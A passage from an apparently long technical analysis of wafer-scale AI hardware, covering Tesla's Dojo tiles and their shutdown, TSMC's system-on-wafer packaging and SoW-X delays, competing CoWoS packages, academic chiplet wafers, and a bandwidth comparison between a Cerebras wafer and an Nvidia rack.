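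A tile has 11 gigabytes of SRAM and a peak dense speed of 25 × 362 teraflops, or about 9 petaflops. It reaches 58% of the dense speed that Xie and colleagues estimated for the WSE-3, with about a third as much processor silicon. Tesla devoted a smaller share of that silicon to memory, though, and the WSE-3 has four times as much SRAM. At rated power, the two deliver almost the same peak arithmetic per kilowatt, although TSMC makes the WSE-3 on a newer process.

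The two presentations differ on the bandwidth at the tile's edge. Talpes and colleagues give 4.5 terabytes per second per edge, or 900 gigabytes per second for each of the five dies along it. *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, by Chang, Kurian and colleagues, gives 9 terabytes per second per edge and 36 for the whole tile. The larger figures probably count both directions. The D1's links support this reading, because 2 terabytes per second over 144 channels is 111 gigabits per second per channel, close to the 112 that a standard high-speed link carries one way. If so, a tile can send 18 terabytes per second while receiving as much, 120 times the 150 gigabytes per second that leave a WSE-3.

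Power reaches the dies from below, as it does on Cerebras's wafer, and most of the heat leaves from the top. Tesla feeds the tile at 52 volts, and 50 converters soldered to the back of the carrier step the voltage down close to the dies, according to *More on: Tesla's AI supercomputer*, a report on a talk by Ganesh Venkataramanan, who then led Dojo. The tile's power supply provides 15 kilowatts, or about 290 amperes at 52 volts. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo* put the chips' share at 10 kilowatts and attributed the rest to power delivery, input and output, and the carrier's wiring. The chips' share alone is 62 watts per square centimetre of D1 silicon, slightly more than the 54 that Cerebras has to remove.

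### From tiles to the ExaPOD

Tesla designed the tile to plug into other tiles through connectors along its edges, which continue the grid of dies with no server or network switch in between. Tesla planned to put six tiles in a tray, two trays in a cabinet and ten cabinets in an "ExaPOD", a machine with more than a million cores.

| | D1 die | Tile | Cabinet | ExaPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 dies | 1 | 25 | 300 | 3,000 |
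| Dense BF16 speed | 362 teraflops | 9.05 petaflops | 109 petaflops | 1.09 exaflops |
| SRAM | 440 MB | 11 GB | 132 GB | 1.32 TB |
| Tile power | – | 15 kW | 180 kW | 1.8 MW |

The cabinet and ExaPOD figures are multiples of the tile's and, after rounding, match the totals Tesla announced. The power figures exclude the host computers and memory cards.

These cards, called Dojo Interface Processors, supply the memory that the D1 lacks. Each has 32 gigabytes of HBM, and five fit along one edge of a tile, for a total of 160 gigabytes. Their links to the tile can carry a combined 4.5 terabytes per second, but their HBM can supply only 4 terabytes per second. The tile's cores can read their own SRAM at about 3,500 terabytes per second in total. In Tesla's layout, the cards sit at both ends of each row of three tiles, so the middle tile has to reach external memory through a neighbour. An ExaPOD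 would have 400 cards and 12.8 terabytes of HBM.

The cards also connect the tiles to the outside world, with much less bandwidth than the tiles have between them. Each card exchanges 32 gigabytes per second with a host computer, so five provide 160 gigabytes per second, about as much as a WSE-3's Ethernet connections. A tile's high edge bandwidth therefore helps it exchange data with other tiles far more than it helps Tesla load data.

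Distance matters on this grid, as it does on a wafer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a message needs about 30 hops to cross the grid, but about four if it leaves through an interface card, passes through an Ethernet switch and returns through another card. But Ethernet has much less bandwidth than the grid, so Tesla intended this shortcut mainly for short messages that keep the cores synchronised.

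The software was supposed to use the fast links to make up for the small memory. Chang and colleagues illustrated this with two layers of a neural network on four tiles:

1. The system keeps one copy of the weights and divides it among the tiles.
2. Just before the first layer runs, the tiles copy the missing weights from each other. Each tile then processes a quarter of the training examples.
3. During that computation, each tile also fetches half of the second layer's weights. It discards the copies it no longer needs.
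4. For the second layer, the tiles work in pairs. Each computes partial sums with its half of the weights, and the pair adds them together.

On slower links, the copying in steps 2 and 3 could take longer than the arithmetic. Tesla claimed "high utilization" for this approach but gave no percentage.

### What Tesla gained by cutting the wafer

Testing the dies before mounting them removes most of the yield problem. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson formula gives each D1 a 52% chance of having no defects. If Tesla mounted untested dies, only about one tile in ten million would have 25 defect-free dies. With testing, Tesla needs about 48 dies to find 25 perfect ones, and fewer if it accepts a die with a dead core. Dojo's software can avoid dead cores as long as every router on the die works, and the routing tables can send traffic around a dead die. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity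 Expansion* (2023) described this testing as Tesla's advantage over Cerebras.

The edge bandwidth also depends on cutting the wafer. On Cerebras's wafer, most of the added transmitters would be wasted in interior fields, but Tesla's tile uses the links on every side of every D1. Of the 100 die edges, 80 face another D1 and 20 face the input and output dies. The input and output dies need circuits that can drive a signal farther, and Tesla could limit those dies to the places where signals leave the tile.

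The drawback is slower communication inside the processor. On a D1, data moves from one core to the next in a single clock cycle, or half a nanosecond at 2 gigahertz. Crossing to the neighbouring die takes 100 nanoseconds, as long as 200 of those hops. Bandwidth also falls at each boundary. Talpes and colleagues give 5 terabytes per second across the middle of a die, 2 between dies and 0.9 from a die to the next tile. Programmers of Cerebras's wafer don't have to plan around such drops between reticle fields.

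Moving data between dies also takes energy, but Tesla's presentations gave no figure per bit. The tile has 40 links between neighbouring D1 dies, and if each carries 2 terabytes per second each way, the total is 160 terabytes per second. At 1 picojoule per bit, that traffic would draw about 1.3 kilowatts, nearly a tenth of the tile's power. At 0.1 picojoules per bit, the order of magnitude that SIGOPS gave for neighbouring parts of a wafer, it would draw about 130 watts.

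Assembly brings a new yield problem. A tile has 65 dies to attach, counting the input and output dies. If each attachment worked 99.9% of the time, 94% of tiles would have no faulty attachments. At 99%, only 52% would. These rates are illustrative, because Tesla published no assembly yield. A manufacturer that has to scrap a tile also loses the good dies already on it, so mistakes cost the most in the last steps of assembly.

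### What Tesla deployed

In 2021 Tesla had a single tile, which SemiAnalysis called "extremely expensive", running in its laboratory. According to SemiAnalysis, Tesla planned to start volume production several times in 2022 but failed each time because of "silicon and system issues". Production began to increase only in mid-2023.

Byrne reported in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* that Tesla expected to have 13 exaflops online by the end of 2023 and 100 a year later, and to spend more than $1 billion on hardware and research. At the D1's rated speed, 100 exaflops would take about 276,000 dies, or 92 ExaPODs. Byrne equated the 100-exaflop target with more than 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which implies 4 petaflops per GPU. An H100 reaches that speed only when it uses 8-bit numbers and skips zeros. At its dense BF16 speed of about 1 petaflop, which is the fairer comparison for the D1, the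 target would equal roughly 100,000 H100s.

It is much less clear what Tesla installed. Its first Dojo supercomputer ran on a mix of Nvidia GPUs and D1 chips, according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*. The cluster's total capacity therefore wouldn't show how much work the tiles did. In January 2024, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, lowered expectations by calling Dojo "a long shot" that Tesla was pursuing alongside Nvidia's chips.

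### The shutdown

In August 2025 Musk ordered Tesla to shut Dojo down. The company disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff to other computing projects, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort*. About 20 people had recently left for DensityAI, a start-up designing hardware and software for AI data centres. Venkataramanan founded the start-up with two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. Chang had presented the Dojo system at Hot Chips, and Floering had co-written the IEEE Micro article.

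Peter Bannon, who led Dojo by then, also left. TechSpot reported that he was joining DensityAI, but Bloomberg said only that he was leaving Tesla. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* later reported that his LinkedIn page described him as retired.

Musk explained that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between one family of chips to run neural networks in its cars and robots and another to train them. He said the future car chips, AI5 and AI6, would be "at least pretty good for training". Once everything had converged on AI6, he wrote, Dojo 2 was "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla had just signed a $16.5 billion agreement with Samsung that covered production of AI6, and it planned to buy more computing from Nvidia and AMD.

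Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) disputed this account. A month earlier, Musk had said that Dojo 2 was good and Dojo 3 would be great. Electrek thought it more likely that the departures had crippled the project and that Musk presented the result as a choice. It also doubted that one chip would suit both jobs, since training usually needs more numerical precision and a car chip has to save power. But the two explanations are compatible. Musk had suggested on a July earnings call that Dojo 3 and AI6 might become "basically the same chip", and a team that expected its project to merge into another would have had a reason to leave.

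The financial record fits either version. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla (2025) recorded $238 million in costs for "supercomputer assets, contract terminations and employee terminations", and attributed them to the convergence of its chip design work. It didn't say how much of that was for Dojo hardware.

None of this is strong evidence against putting tested dies on a wafer-sized carrier. The 2022 delays come closest, since "system issues" could include problems with the carrier or its power supply, but SemiAnalysis didn't single out either. A high price for one laboratory tile is weak evidence of the price in volume.

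The shortage of memory is a more specific criticism, but it concerns the D1 die rather than the wafer-sized carrier. Tesla chose not to connect the die directly to external memory, and the carrier didn't require that choice. Memory cards were already part of Tesla's plan at its 2021 presentation, where it described interface processors with shared DRAM, according to TweakTown's transcript. SemiAnalysis nevertheless wrote that Tesla had to add the cards after the presentation because the chips had too little memory.

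There is even less evidence about software. Chang and colleagues showed that preparing video for one of Tesla's models took several times the capacity of a single host computer, so they designed a way to spread that work across extra hosts. This bottleneck would have affected GPUs too. Without published training results, outsiders can't tell whether Dojo's compilers kept the tiles busy.

Some of Dojo's engineers still work on packaging. Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, joined DensityAI in July 2026 to run packaging and system hardware, according to DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026).

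### Dojo 3

As he closed the project in August 2025, Musk proposed putting many AI5 or AI6 chips on one board to reduce the cost and complexity of network cables, and wrote in a post quoted by Grabien that "one could call that Dojo 3". In July he had mentioned 5 to 12 chips per board. Like the tile, the board would replace cables with short links, but it would be an ordinary circuit board.

By April 2026 Musk was again listing Dojo 3 as a chip in development, separate from AI6. Tom's Hardware took this to mean Tesla hadn't given up on system-on-wafer processors, but Musk's post didn't mention packaging.

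Tesla first described Dojo 3, or D3, in technical terms in its November 2026 roadmap. The chip will abandon the SRAM-based design and combine several dies with stacked HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. It will use both 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on a carrier, and 3D packaging, which stacks them, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). Some versions also appear to be meant for space, where they would have to withstand radiation.

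The HBM would address the D1's main weakness. It also suggests that Tesla has moved away from using the same chip for cars and training, because the car chip AI6 (renamed SI6 in the roadmap) will probably not use HBM.

Tesla hasn't disclosed whether D3 will use a wafer-sized carrier. ServerNews describes the design as a major departure from the D1's system-on-wafer, but 2.5D packaging can mean an ordinary package with a few dies or a carrier as large as a wafer. The roadmap also gives no speed, memory capacity, manufacturing process or date for D3.

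The roadmap may not be a reliable guide. 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese report on it, calls one slide "alleged" and says the slide lists the wrong manufacturing process for Tesla's current car chip. Tesla's plans also change quickly. Musk has since cancelled AI4.5, the planned next chip for Tesla's cars, according to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*.

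## TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging

TSMC made the carrier for Tesla's tile with a technique that it presented in 2020 and later offered to other customers. It has since announced SoW-X, a larger version that adds HBM. SoW-X would combine the short links of a wafer with the large memory of a GPU package. But TSMC has delayed SoW-X production from 2027 to 2029, and ordinary packages are growing quickly in the meantime.

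### How TSMC assembles a wafer

TSMC called the original technique InFO_SoW, for "integrated fan-out system-on-wafer". "Fan-out" refers to copper wiring that spreads beyond the edges of each die. The assembly has four steps:

1. TSMC prints the dies on ordinary wafers, tests them and cuts them apart.
2. It places the dies that passed on a round carrier wafer. For Dojo, it filled the blank spots around them to make the wafer uniform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*.
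3. It builds layers of copper lines and insulation across the dies to connect them. Packaging engineers call these redistribution layers.
4. It attaches power converters and connectors to the wired side and a liquid-cooled plate to the other.

According to SemiWiki, TSMC now has two variants, which differ in whether the dies or the wiring come first. SoW-P keeps the original order, with the dies placed before the wiring is added. For SoW-X, TSMC first builds a wafer-sized interposer, a carrier that holds the wiring, and then adds the dies. This lets TSMC reject an interposer with flawed wiring before committing any dies to it, whereas a wiring flaw in SoW-P may mean losing good dies that are already in place.

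Makers of large packages test the separate dies, the partly assembled wafer, the full assembly and the finished product. In a chart from the wafer-testing conference SWTest (2026), these stages add up to more than six weeks. If the early tests miss a fault, the maker therefore loses time as well as silicon.

### The version used for Dojo

TSMC described InFO_SoW in 2020 at the Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC), the main research meeting on chip packaging. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) summarised the results and compared the wafer with a multichip module, a conventional package whose dies sit face down on an organic board.

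InFO_SoW used copper lines 5 micrometres wide with 5-micrometre gaps, half the width and spacing of those in the module. Twice as many lines fit in the same space, which doubles the bandwidth per millimetre. The lines are also smoother, which reduced signal loss by 0.7 decibels over 30 millimetres at 28 gigahertz. The transmitter can therefore use about 15% less power to deliver the same signal, which matches the saving Yu reported. Over 20 millimetres the saving was 10%.

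These savings are much smaller than the 10 to 100 times that SIGOPS estimated for a wafer over board-level links. Yu compares wires of equal length, so his figures include the effect of better copper but not the gain from shorter paths. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 454 TSMC Exhibits Packaging Prowess at Virtual ECTC 2020* (2020) notes that InFO_SoW keeps signals on the wafer instead of sending them through a circuit board and back, as the conventional design does.

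Power delivery improved more. The impedance of the power path fell by 97% because the current no longer had to cross a package substrate or a circuit board. Lower impedance means the voltage sags less when the chips suddenly draw more current.

TSMC also tested the cooling, using modules that imitated a real power supply and cold plate. The test assembly gave off 7,000 watts and stayed below 90°C. At the stated density of 1.2 watts per square millimetre, the heat came from about 5,800 square millimetres, well short of a full wafer. The density was roughly twice that of Tesla's tile or Cerebras's WSE-3.

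Reports differ on how much the wafer reduces mechanical stress. 3D InCites wrote that stress in the fragile insulating layers of the dies was 60% lower than in a conventional package that had already passed its tests, and attributed this to the soft, thick insulation between the wires. Yu's summary puts the stress at less than 60% of the conventional value, which is a reduction of more than 40%. Both reports give lower stress for the wafer, but TSMC obtained the result from a computer model.

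As of April 2024, Tesla was the only company to have adopted InFO_SoW, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to go 3D with wafer-sized processors*. The article says the wafer had only the memory inside its dies, required all dies to be made with the same manufacturing process, and did not support stacked dies. Yu had listed memory and input-output dies among the parts InFO_SoW could combine, so at least some of these limits may come from the product TSMC was making rather than the technique.

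TSMC (2024) introduced the broader name System-on-Wafer (SoW) and announced that its first version, a "logic-only" wafer, was already in production. This was the Dojo wafer, and SoW-P continues the same approach. *TSMC's SoW Renaissance* (SEMIVISION, 2025) described both SoW-P and SoW-X as moving from research into early deployment.

### SoW-X

In its 2024 announcement, TSMC also promised a second version, ready in 2027, that would use CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which TSMC uses to put processors and HBM side by side in ordinary AI packages. TSMC (2025) named this version SoW-X and scheduled volume production for 2027. TSMC (2026) gave the date as 2029 without mentioning a delay, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum* reported the same date.

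In 2025 TSMC promised that SoW-X would have 40 times the computing power of its current CoWoS packages, and in 2026 it described SoW-X as "40-reticle size". The first figure measures computing power and the second measures area. Forty reticles is about 34,300 square millimetres, 7.3 times the area of the 5.5-reticle package now in production. To reach 40 times the computing power, SoW-X would also need about five times as much computing power per square millimetre. Newer transistors and stacked dies could provide part of that increase, but TSMC has not published a breakdown.

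Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, gave a higher number in June 2026, saying that wafer-level integration could join 58 reticle-sized dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026). At the full reticle limit, 58 dies would cover about 49,800 square millimetres, which is larger than Cerebras's square chip and would take up about 70% of a round wafer. That would leave little room for HBM, so Zhang may have meant a wafer that carries only logic.

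The version with memory would have 60 HBM stacks on a 40-reticle wafer, according to Zuhair in *TSMC's Cutting-Edge SoW-X Packaging Set For Mass Production By 2027*. At 36 gigabytes each, the stacks would hold 2.16 terabytes, 49 times as much as the SRAM on a WSE-3. Stacks made in 2029 will probably hold more.

SoW-X would draw up to 17,000 watts, according to TSMC figures in PC Gamer's *TSMC's next generation of system-on-wafer packaging*. Spread over 40 reticles, that is about 50 watts per square centimetre, slightly less than Cerebras already removes from the WSE-3 and less than half the density in TSMC's 2020 cooling test. Total heat is therefore unlikely to limit SoW-X, but local hot spots could still be a problem because HBM tolerates less heat than logic.

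PC Gamer also reports that SoW-X would do 65% more work per watt than a cluster connected by PCIe, the standard link between a server's main processor and its add-in cards, so the same work would take about 39% less energy. This is a useful gain, but well short of the "orders of magnitude" improvement TSMC promised in its 2024 announcement. PCIe is also a weak baseline, because Nvidia connects the GPUs in its racks with NVLink, its own much faster link. The advantage over a modern rack is probably smaller.

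### Customers and design work

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls massive 1000W-class multi-chiplet processors* reported that only Cerebras and Tesla were using wafer-level integration in April 2025, and that TSMC expected others to follow. Of the two, only Tesla was a customer for wafers assembled from separate chips, because Cerebras leaves its wafer uncut. Tesla closed Dojo in August 2025. TSMC's 2026 announcement named no customer for SoW-X.

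Some public evidence suggests that engineers are preparing designs for SoW-X. Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms, has simulated SoW-X links using Cadence software, according to Design & Reuse's *High-Speed Heterogeneous Integration with Multiphysics Analysis for TSMC SoW-X*. One type of link carries 212 gigabits per second per connection, and another, for short hops between dies, carries 64.

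The simulations dealt with crosstalk, the unwanted signal that one wire induces in its neighbours. In GUC's first design, crosstalk at the far end of the wire was −27 decibels, or about 1/500 of the original signal's power. The specification allowed at most −40 decibels, or 1/10,000. GUC used the software to find where the fields leaked, then reduced far-end crosstalk to −60 decibels, or one millionth. Near-end crosstalk fell from −46 to −74 decibels, against a limit of −65. GUC therefore appears to have a workable design for these links, but it has not announced a product that will use them.

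### Conventional packages are catching up

In a conventional CoWoS package, the dies and HBM sit on an interposer. TSMC mounts the interposer on an organic substrate, which goes on a circuit board. The oldest variant uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. According to TSMC's *CoWoS*, this variant works for interposer sizes up to about 3.3 reticles, and larger packages use either redistribution layers or small silicon bridges embedded where two dies need dense connections.

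Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that yields of the 5.5-reticle packages now in production consistently exceeded 98% and reached 99% for some products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). He also said that TSMC had cut the time to develop each CoWoS generation from about two years to one.

The table compares the planned packages with a SoW-X wafer of 40 reticles and 60 HBM stacks. The last two columns show how many packages are needed to match that wafer's carrier area and its HBM stack count.

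| CoWoS package | Production | HBM stacks | Packages to match area | Packages to match HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | Now | Up to 12 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 9.5 reticles | 2027 | 12 or more | 4.2 | 5 or fewer |
| 14 reticles | 2028 | 20 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Over 14 reticles | 2029 | Up to 24 | Under 2.9 | 2.5 |

This growth makes the delay to SoW-X more important. Under TSMC's 2025 plan, SoW-X would have arrived in the same year as a package about a quarter of its size, but it is now due in the same year as a package more than a third of its size.

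TSMC says each 14-reticle package holds about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, so three packages would hold about 30 dies and 60 stacks. Tom's Hardware reports 20 compute dies per package, but it describes them as stacked, so it may be counting two layers in each of 10 positions.

Joining three such packages on one wafer keeps the traffic between them on fine copper wiring instead of sending it through the substrates and the circuit board. This would help most with work that needs about 30 dies to exchange data constantly, and much less with a model that needs a full rack. An NVL72 rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs has 576 HBM stacks, nearly ten times as many as the wafer, so an operator would have to connect several wafers with longer links to get the same number.

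He identified memory and ABF, an insulating film used in organic substrates, as the main bottlenecks for AI hardware. The wafer could also ease the ABF bottleneck, because an assembly without organic substrates would use less of the film, but it would need just as much memory.

Intel is enlarging its packages too. According to TrendForce, it says its EMIB-T technology now supports packages of more than 6 reticles, and it plans more than 12 by 2028. Its yields were reportedly about 90% in May 2026 (Focus Taiwan), well below those TSMC gives for CoWoS.

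### Round wafers and square panels

Round interposer wafers limit both the size of a conventional package and the share of the wafer that manufacturers can use, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). A square 14-reticle interposer would be about 110 millimetres on a side. Four of them in a two-by-two block would measure 310 millimetres from corner to corner, too large for a 300-millimetre wafer. Manufacturers may get around this by placing two smaller pieces on one substrate, which is how the SWTest chart labels packages of 12 or 14 reticles. The larger conventional packages would then have a seam in the middle, unlike SoW-X.

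Manufacturers could also switch from round wafers to rectangular panels. The first panels will measure 310 by 310 millimetres, 36% more area than a wafer, and later ones could reach 750 by 620. Zhang said panel tools could not yet make wiring as fine as wafer tools can, and he presented panels as an additional option. TSMC expected to finish its first pilot line in June 2026. Tom's Hardware considers 2029 or 2030 realistic for the first products, about when SoW-X is due.

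### What an assembled wafer gives up

A wafer assembled from separate dies gives a designer much more freedom than Cerebras's uncut wafer. The designer can buy HBM from a memory maker, make the compute dies on the newest process and put the input and output circuits on a cheaper one.

The main performance drawback is coarser wiring. A 5-micrometre line with a 5-micrometre gap allows 100 lines per millimetre in each layer. CoWoS redistribution layers, with 2-micrometre lines and gaps, allow 250. Yu gives 0.4 micrometres for the lines and gaps in TSMC's silicon bridges, which works out to 1,250. If SoW-X uses bridges, its links could therefore be far denser than Dojo's, and SEMIVISION lists their adoption among the topics of TSMC's 2025 ECTC paper. Even then, a signal between dies has to pass through a solder bump, the bridge and another bump, whereas on Cerebras's wafer it stays in the chip's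 own metal layers.

Assembly yield is the larger commercial risk. Suppose that faults occur independently and in proportion to area, and that 98% of 5.5-reticle packages work. A 40-reticle wafer has 7.3 times the area, so its expected yield is 0.98 to the power of 7.3, or 86%. If 99% of packages work, the wafer yield is 93%. A manufacturer would scrap 1 to 2% of its dies and memory if it made separate packages, but 7 to 14% if it made wafers, unless it could repair the faulty assemblies or sell them with a part switched off. Scrapping that much memory would be expensive while HBM is scarce.

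The real figure could be worse, because silicon and organic materials expand by different amounts, which bends large assemblies. If this bending, called warpage, is too large, some solder bumps fail to touch. For a given curvature, the height of the bow increases with the square of the width.

*Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues at TSMC (ECTC 2023), reports how much a package smaller than a wafer warps. The mechanical sample was 91 millimetres square and held 4.8 reticles of dies. It had redistribution layers between the dies and the substrate to absorb strain, and a stiffening ring around the edge. The package warped by at most 200 micrometres at room temperature and 120 at 240°C, near solder's melting point. At the same room-temperature curvature, a 300-millimetre wafer would bow by about 2.2 millimetres.

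Hou and colleagues present their structure as a path to wafer-scale packaging, but the evidence is preliminary. They tested only the mechanics of their samples, and each result in the reliability tests, which used a version with fewer real dies, came from one or two samples. They also found that ordinary equipment for attaching an interposer to its substrate becomes a bottleneck once the interposer is 75 to 85 millimetres long. InFO_SoW avoids that step because it has no organic substrate, though TSMC must still keep the wafer flat while attaching the power converters and cold plate.

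Intel's experience suggests that this is hard. Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel's test package, which was 240 millimetres square, or about 67 reticles in area, warped severely. Intel's construction differs from TSMC's, so SoW-X may not have the same trouble, but the result makes warpage a plausible reason for the delay, which TSMC has not explained.

### A 2,048-chiplet design from UCLA and Illinois

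TSMC publishes little about how a customer would design a processor for an assembled wafer. *Designing a 2048-Chiplet, 14336-Core Waferscale Processor* (Pal, Liu and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, gives a much fuller account. It describes a machine made of chiplets, which are small dies meant to be combined.

The university design has a grid of 32 by 32 tiles. Each tile pairs a compute chiplet, which has 14 small Arm cores, with a memory chiplet. The chiplets sit on a silicon wafer that contains only wiring, and they connect to it through copper pillars 10 micrometres apart. The assembly covers about 15,100 square millimetres, close to the silicon area of Tesla's tile, but it uses 2,048 small chiplets instead of 25 large dies. The chiplets average less than 7.5 square millimetres each, so at 0.1 defects per square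 centimetre, more than 99% of them would have no defects.

Small chiplets shift the yield problem from the silicon to the bonds. A compute chiplet has about 2,000 connections. If each connection used one pillar and 99.99% of pillars bonded properly, about 18% of the compute chiplets, or nearly 190 per wafer, would have a bad connection. The researchers therefore gave every connection two pillars, so it fails only if both pillars do. This reduces the share of chiplets with a bad connection to about 1 in 50,000.

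They also planned for tiles that fail anyway by giving the wafer two separate networks. One sends messages along the rows and then the columns, and the other does the reverse. Unless the sender and receiver share a row or column, the two routes pass through different tiles, so a single dead tile along the way can block only one of them.

Power was easier to deliver than on a commercial wafer because the cores run at only 300 megahertz. The machine would draw about 725 watts. The designers feed it from the edges at 2.5 volts, which takes 290 amperes, and let the voltage fall to about 1.4 volts at the middle. Regulators in each chiplet then produce a steady supply. This method would not work for a WSE-3, which needs about 25,000 amperes.

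The machine's speed is 4.3 trillion operations per second, calculated as one operation per core per clock cycle. A single D1 die is rated at more than 80 times that, though for a different kind of operation. The design is useful mainly for its methods of bonding, routing and testing, and gives little indication of how fast a commercial assembled wafer would be.

### Chinese designs using older processes

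Chinese researchers have an additional reason to study large assemblies. US export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chipmaking processes, and a designer limited to older transistors can compensate by using more silicon. Judging by the transistor counts of Cerebras's wafers, a 16-nanometre process needs about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 5-nanometre one to hold the same number of transistors. The larger machine would also use more electricity for the same work, because older transistors are less efficient.

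The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a processor called Zhejiang, which Han, Xu and colleagues described in *The Big Chip* (2023). It is a fairly familiar kind of multi-chip processor, with 16 chiplets made on a 22-nanometre process. Each chiplet has 16 cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set, for a total of 256. The researchers wrote that the architecture could grow to 100 chiplets, or 1,600 cores, and discussed extending it to a whole wafer, but they implemented only the 16-chiplet version.

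Hu and colleagues, who wrote the survey of wafer-scale computing, are based mainly at Tsinghua University, where work has concentrated on design methods. A related study, *WSC-LLM* (2025), models wafers assembled from separate dies and searches for a good way to divide the area between computing, memory and links for running a language model. Such models can show which designs are worth building, but they largely assume that the bonds yield well and the wafer stays flat, both of which TSMC still has to achieve for SoW-X.

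## Bandwidth: a Cerebras wafer against an Nvidia rack

TSMC doesn't expect to produce SoW-X before 2029, so for now a buyer who needs more silicon than one package can hold mostly chooses between Cerebras's wafers and a rack of GPUs. Cerebras bases much of its case on bandwidth. In August 2026 it claimed an advantage of more than 200 times, comparing the 53.5 petabytes per second of fabric bandwidth on one WSE-3 Turbo with the 260 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth in Nvidia's newest rack. The division is correct, but the two totals measure different things, and for some traffic the rack can move several times as much data as the wafer.

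### The two machines

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and consists of two dies that Nvidia says are about the size of the reticle limit. The rack's 144 GPU dies cover at most 124,000 square millimetres, compared with about 139,000 for the three wafers in a CS-4. The two racks also seem to draw similar power, so comparing the racks is fairer than comparing a wafer with a GPU. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* used racks of equal size for the same reason.

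Nvidia has changed the rack's specifications since Cerebras made its comparison. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVLink bandwidth fell from 260 to 216 terabytes per second and memory bandwidth from 1,580 to 1,400. Memory capacity and arithmetic speed stayed the same, and the rack's ordinary network bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4. With the new NVLink figure, Cerebras's ratio would be 248.

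The table uses Nvidia's current specifications and the Cerebras specifications reported in ServeTheHome and StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. The bandwidth across the middle and most of the delays are estimates, explained below.

| | WSE-3 Turbo | CS-4 (three wafers) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 44 GB SRAM | 132 GB SRAM | 20.7 TB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
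| Advertised total of internal links | 53.5 PB/s | 160.5 PB/s | 0.216 PB/s |
| Bandwidth across the middle, each way | About 11 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s between wafers | 54 TB/s |
| Bandwidth out of the unit, each way | 0.3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 16.2 TB/s |
| Delay | 0.34 µs from side to side | 2 µs between wafers | About 1.1 µs between GPUs |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 25–31 petaflops | 75–94 petaflops | 288 petaflops |
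| Power | 40–54 kW | 120–160 kW | About 180 kW |

The power figures are rough. The Cerebras ranges combine The Register's estimate for a rack with ServeTheHome's for a wafer. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts per rack. This figure presumably includes each rack's share of cooling and other equipment, so the rack itself would draw less.

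### What the two totals count

Cerebras's total is the combined bandwidth of the links between 900,000 cores and their immediate neighbours, which are about 0.2 millimetres away. A byte travelling from one side of the wafer to the other uses capacity on about 950 of these links.

Nvidia's total bandwidth is the sum of what 72 GPUs can send and receive through switches. In the previous generation of the rack, each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one to each of 18 switch chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Data therefore passes through a single switch between any two GPUs. Each byte uses capacity once at the sender and once at the receiver.

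The NVLink figure includes both directions. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) lists 1.8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's earlier B200 GPU, or 900 gigabytes per second each way. By the same convention, a Rubin GPU's 3 terabytes per second is 1.5 terabytes per second each way, so the 72 GPUs can send a combined 108 terabytes per second.

Cerebras's total also includes data that neighbouring cores exchange over the fabric, even when they are in the same printed field. On a GPU, that traffic would use the chip's own wires, which the NVLink figure leaves out. Xie and colleagues likewise note that the comparison is not like-for-like, since it sets traffic inside a wafer against traffic that has to leave a GPU's package.

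We can correct for this by counting only the links that cross from one field to the next. Suppose the cores form a square grid of about 949 by 949, and each link carries 32 bits per clock cycle at 2.8 gigahertz, or 11.2 gigabytes per second, in each direction. The 12 by 7 layout of fields has 11 internal boundaries one way and 6 the other, and about 949 links cross each of these 17 boundaries. Together, these roughly 16,100 links can carry 360 terabytes per second, counting both directions.

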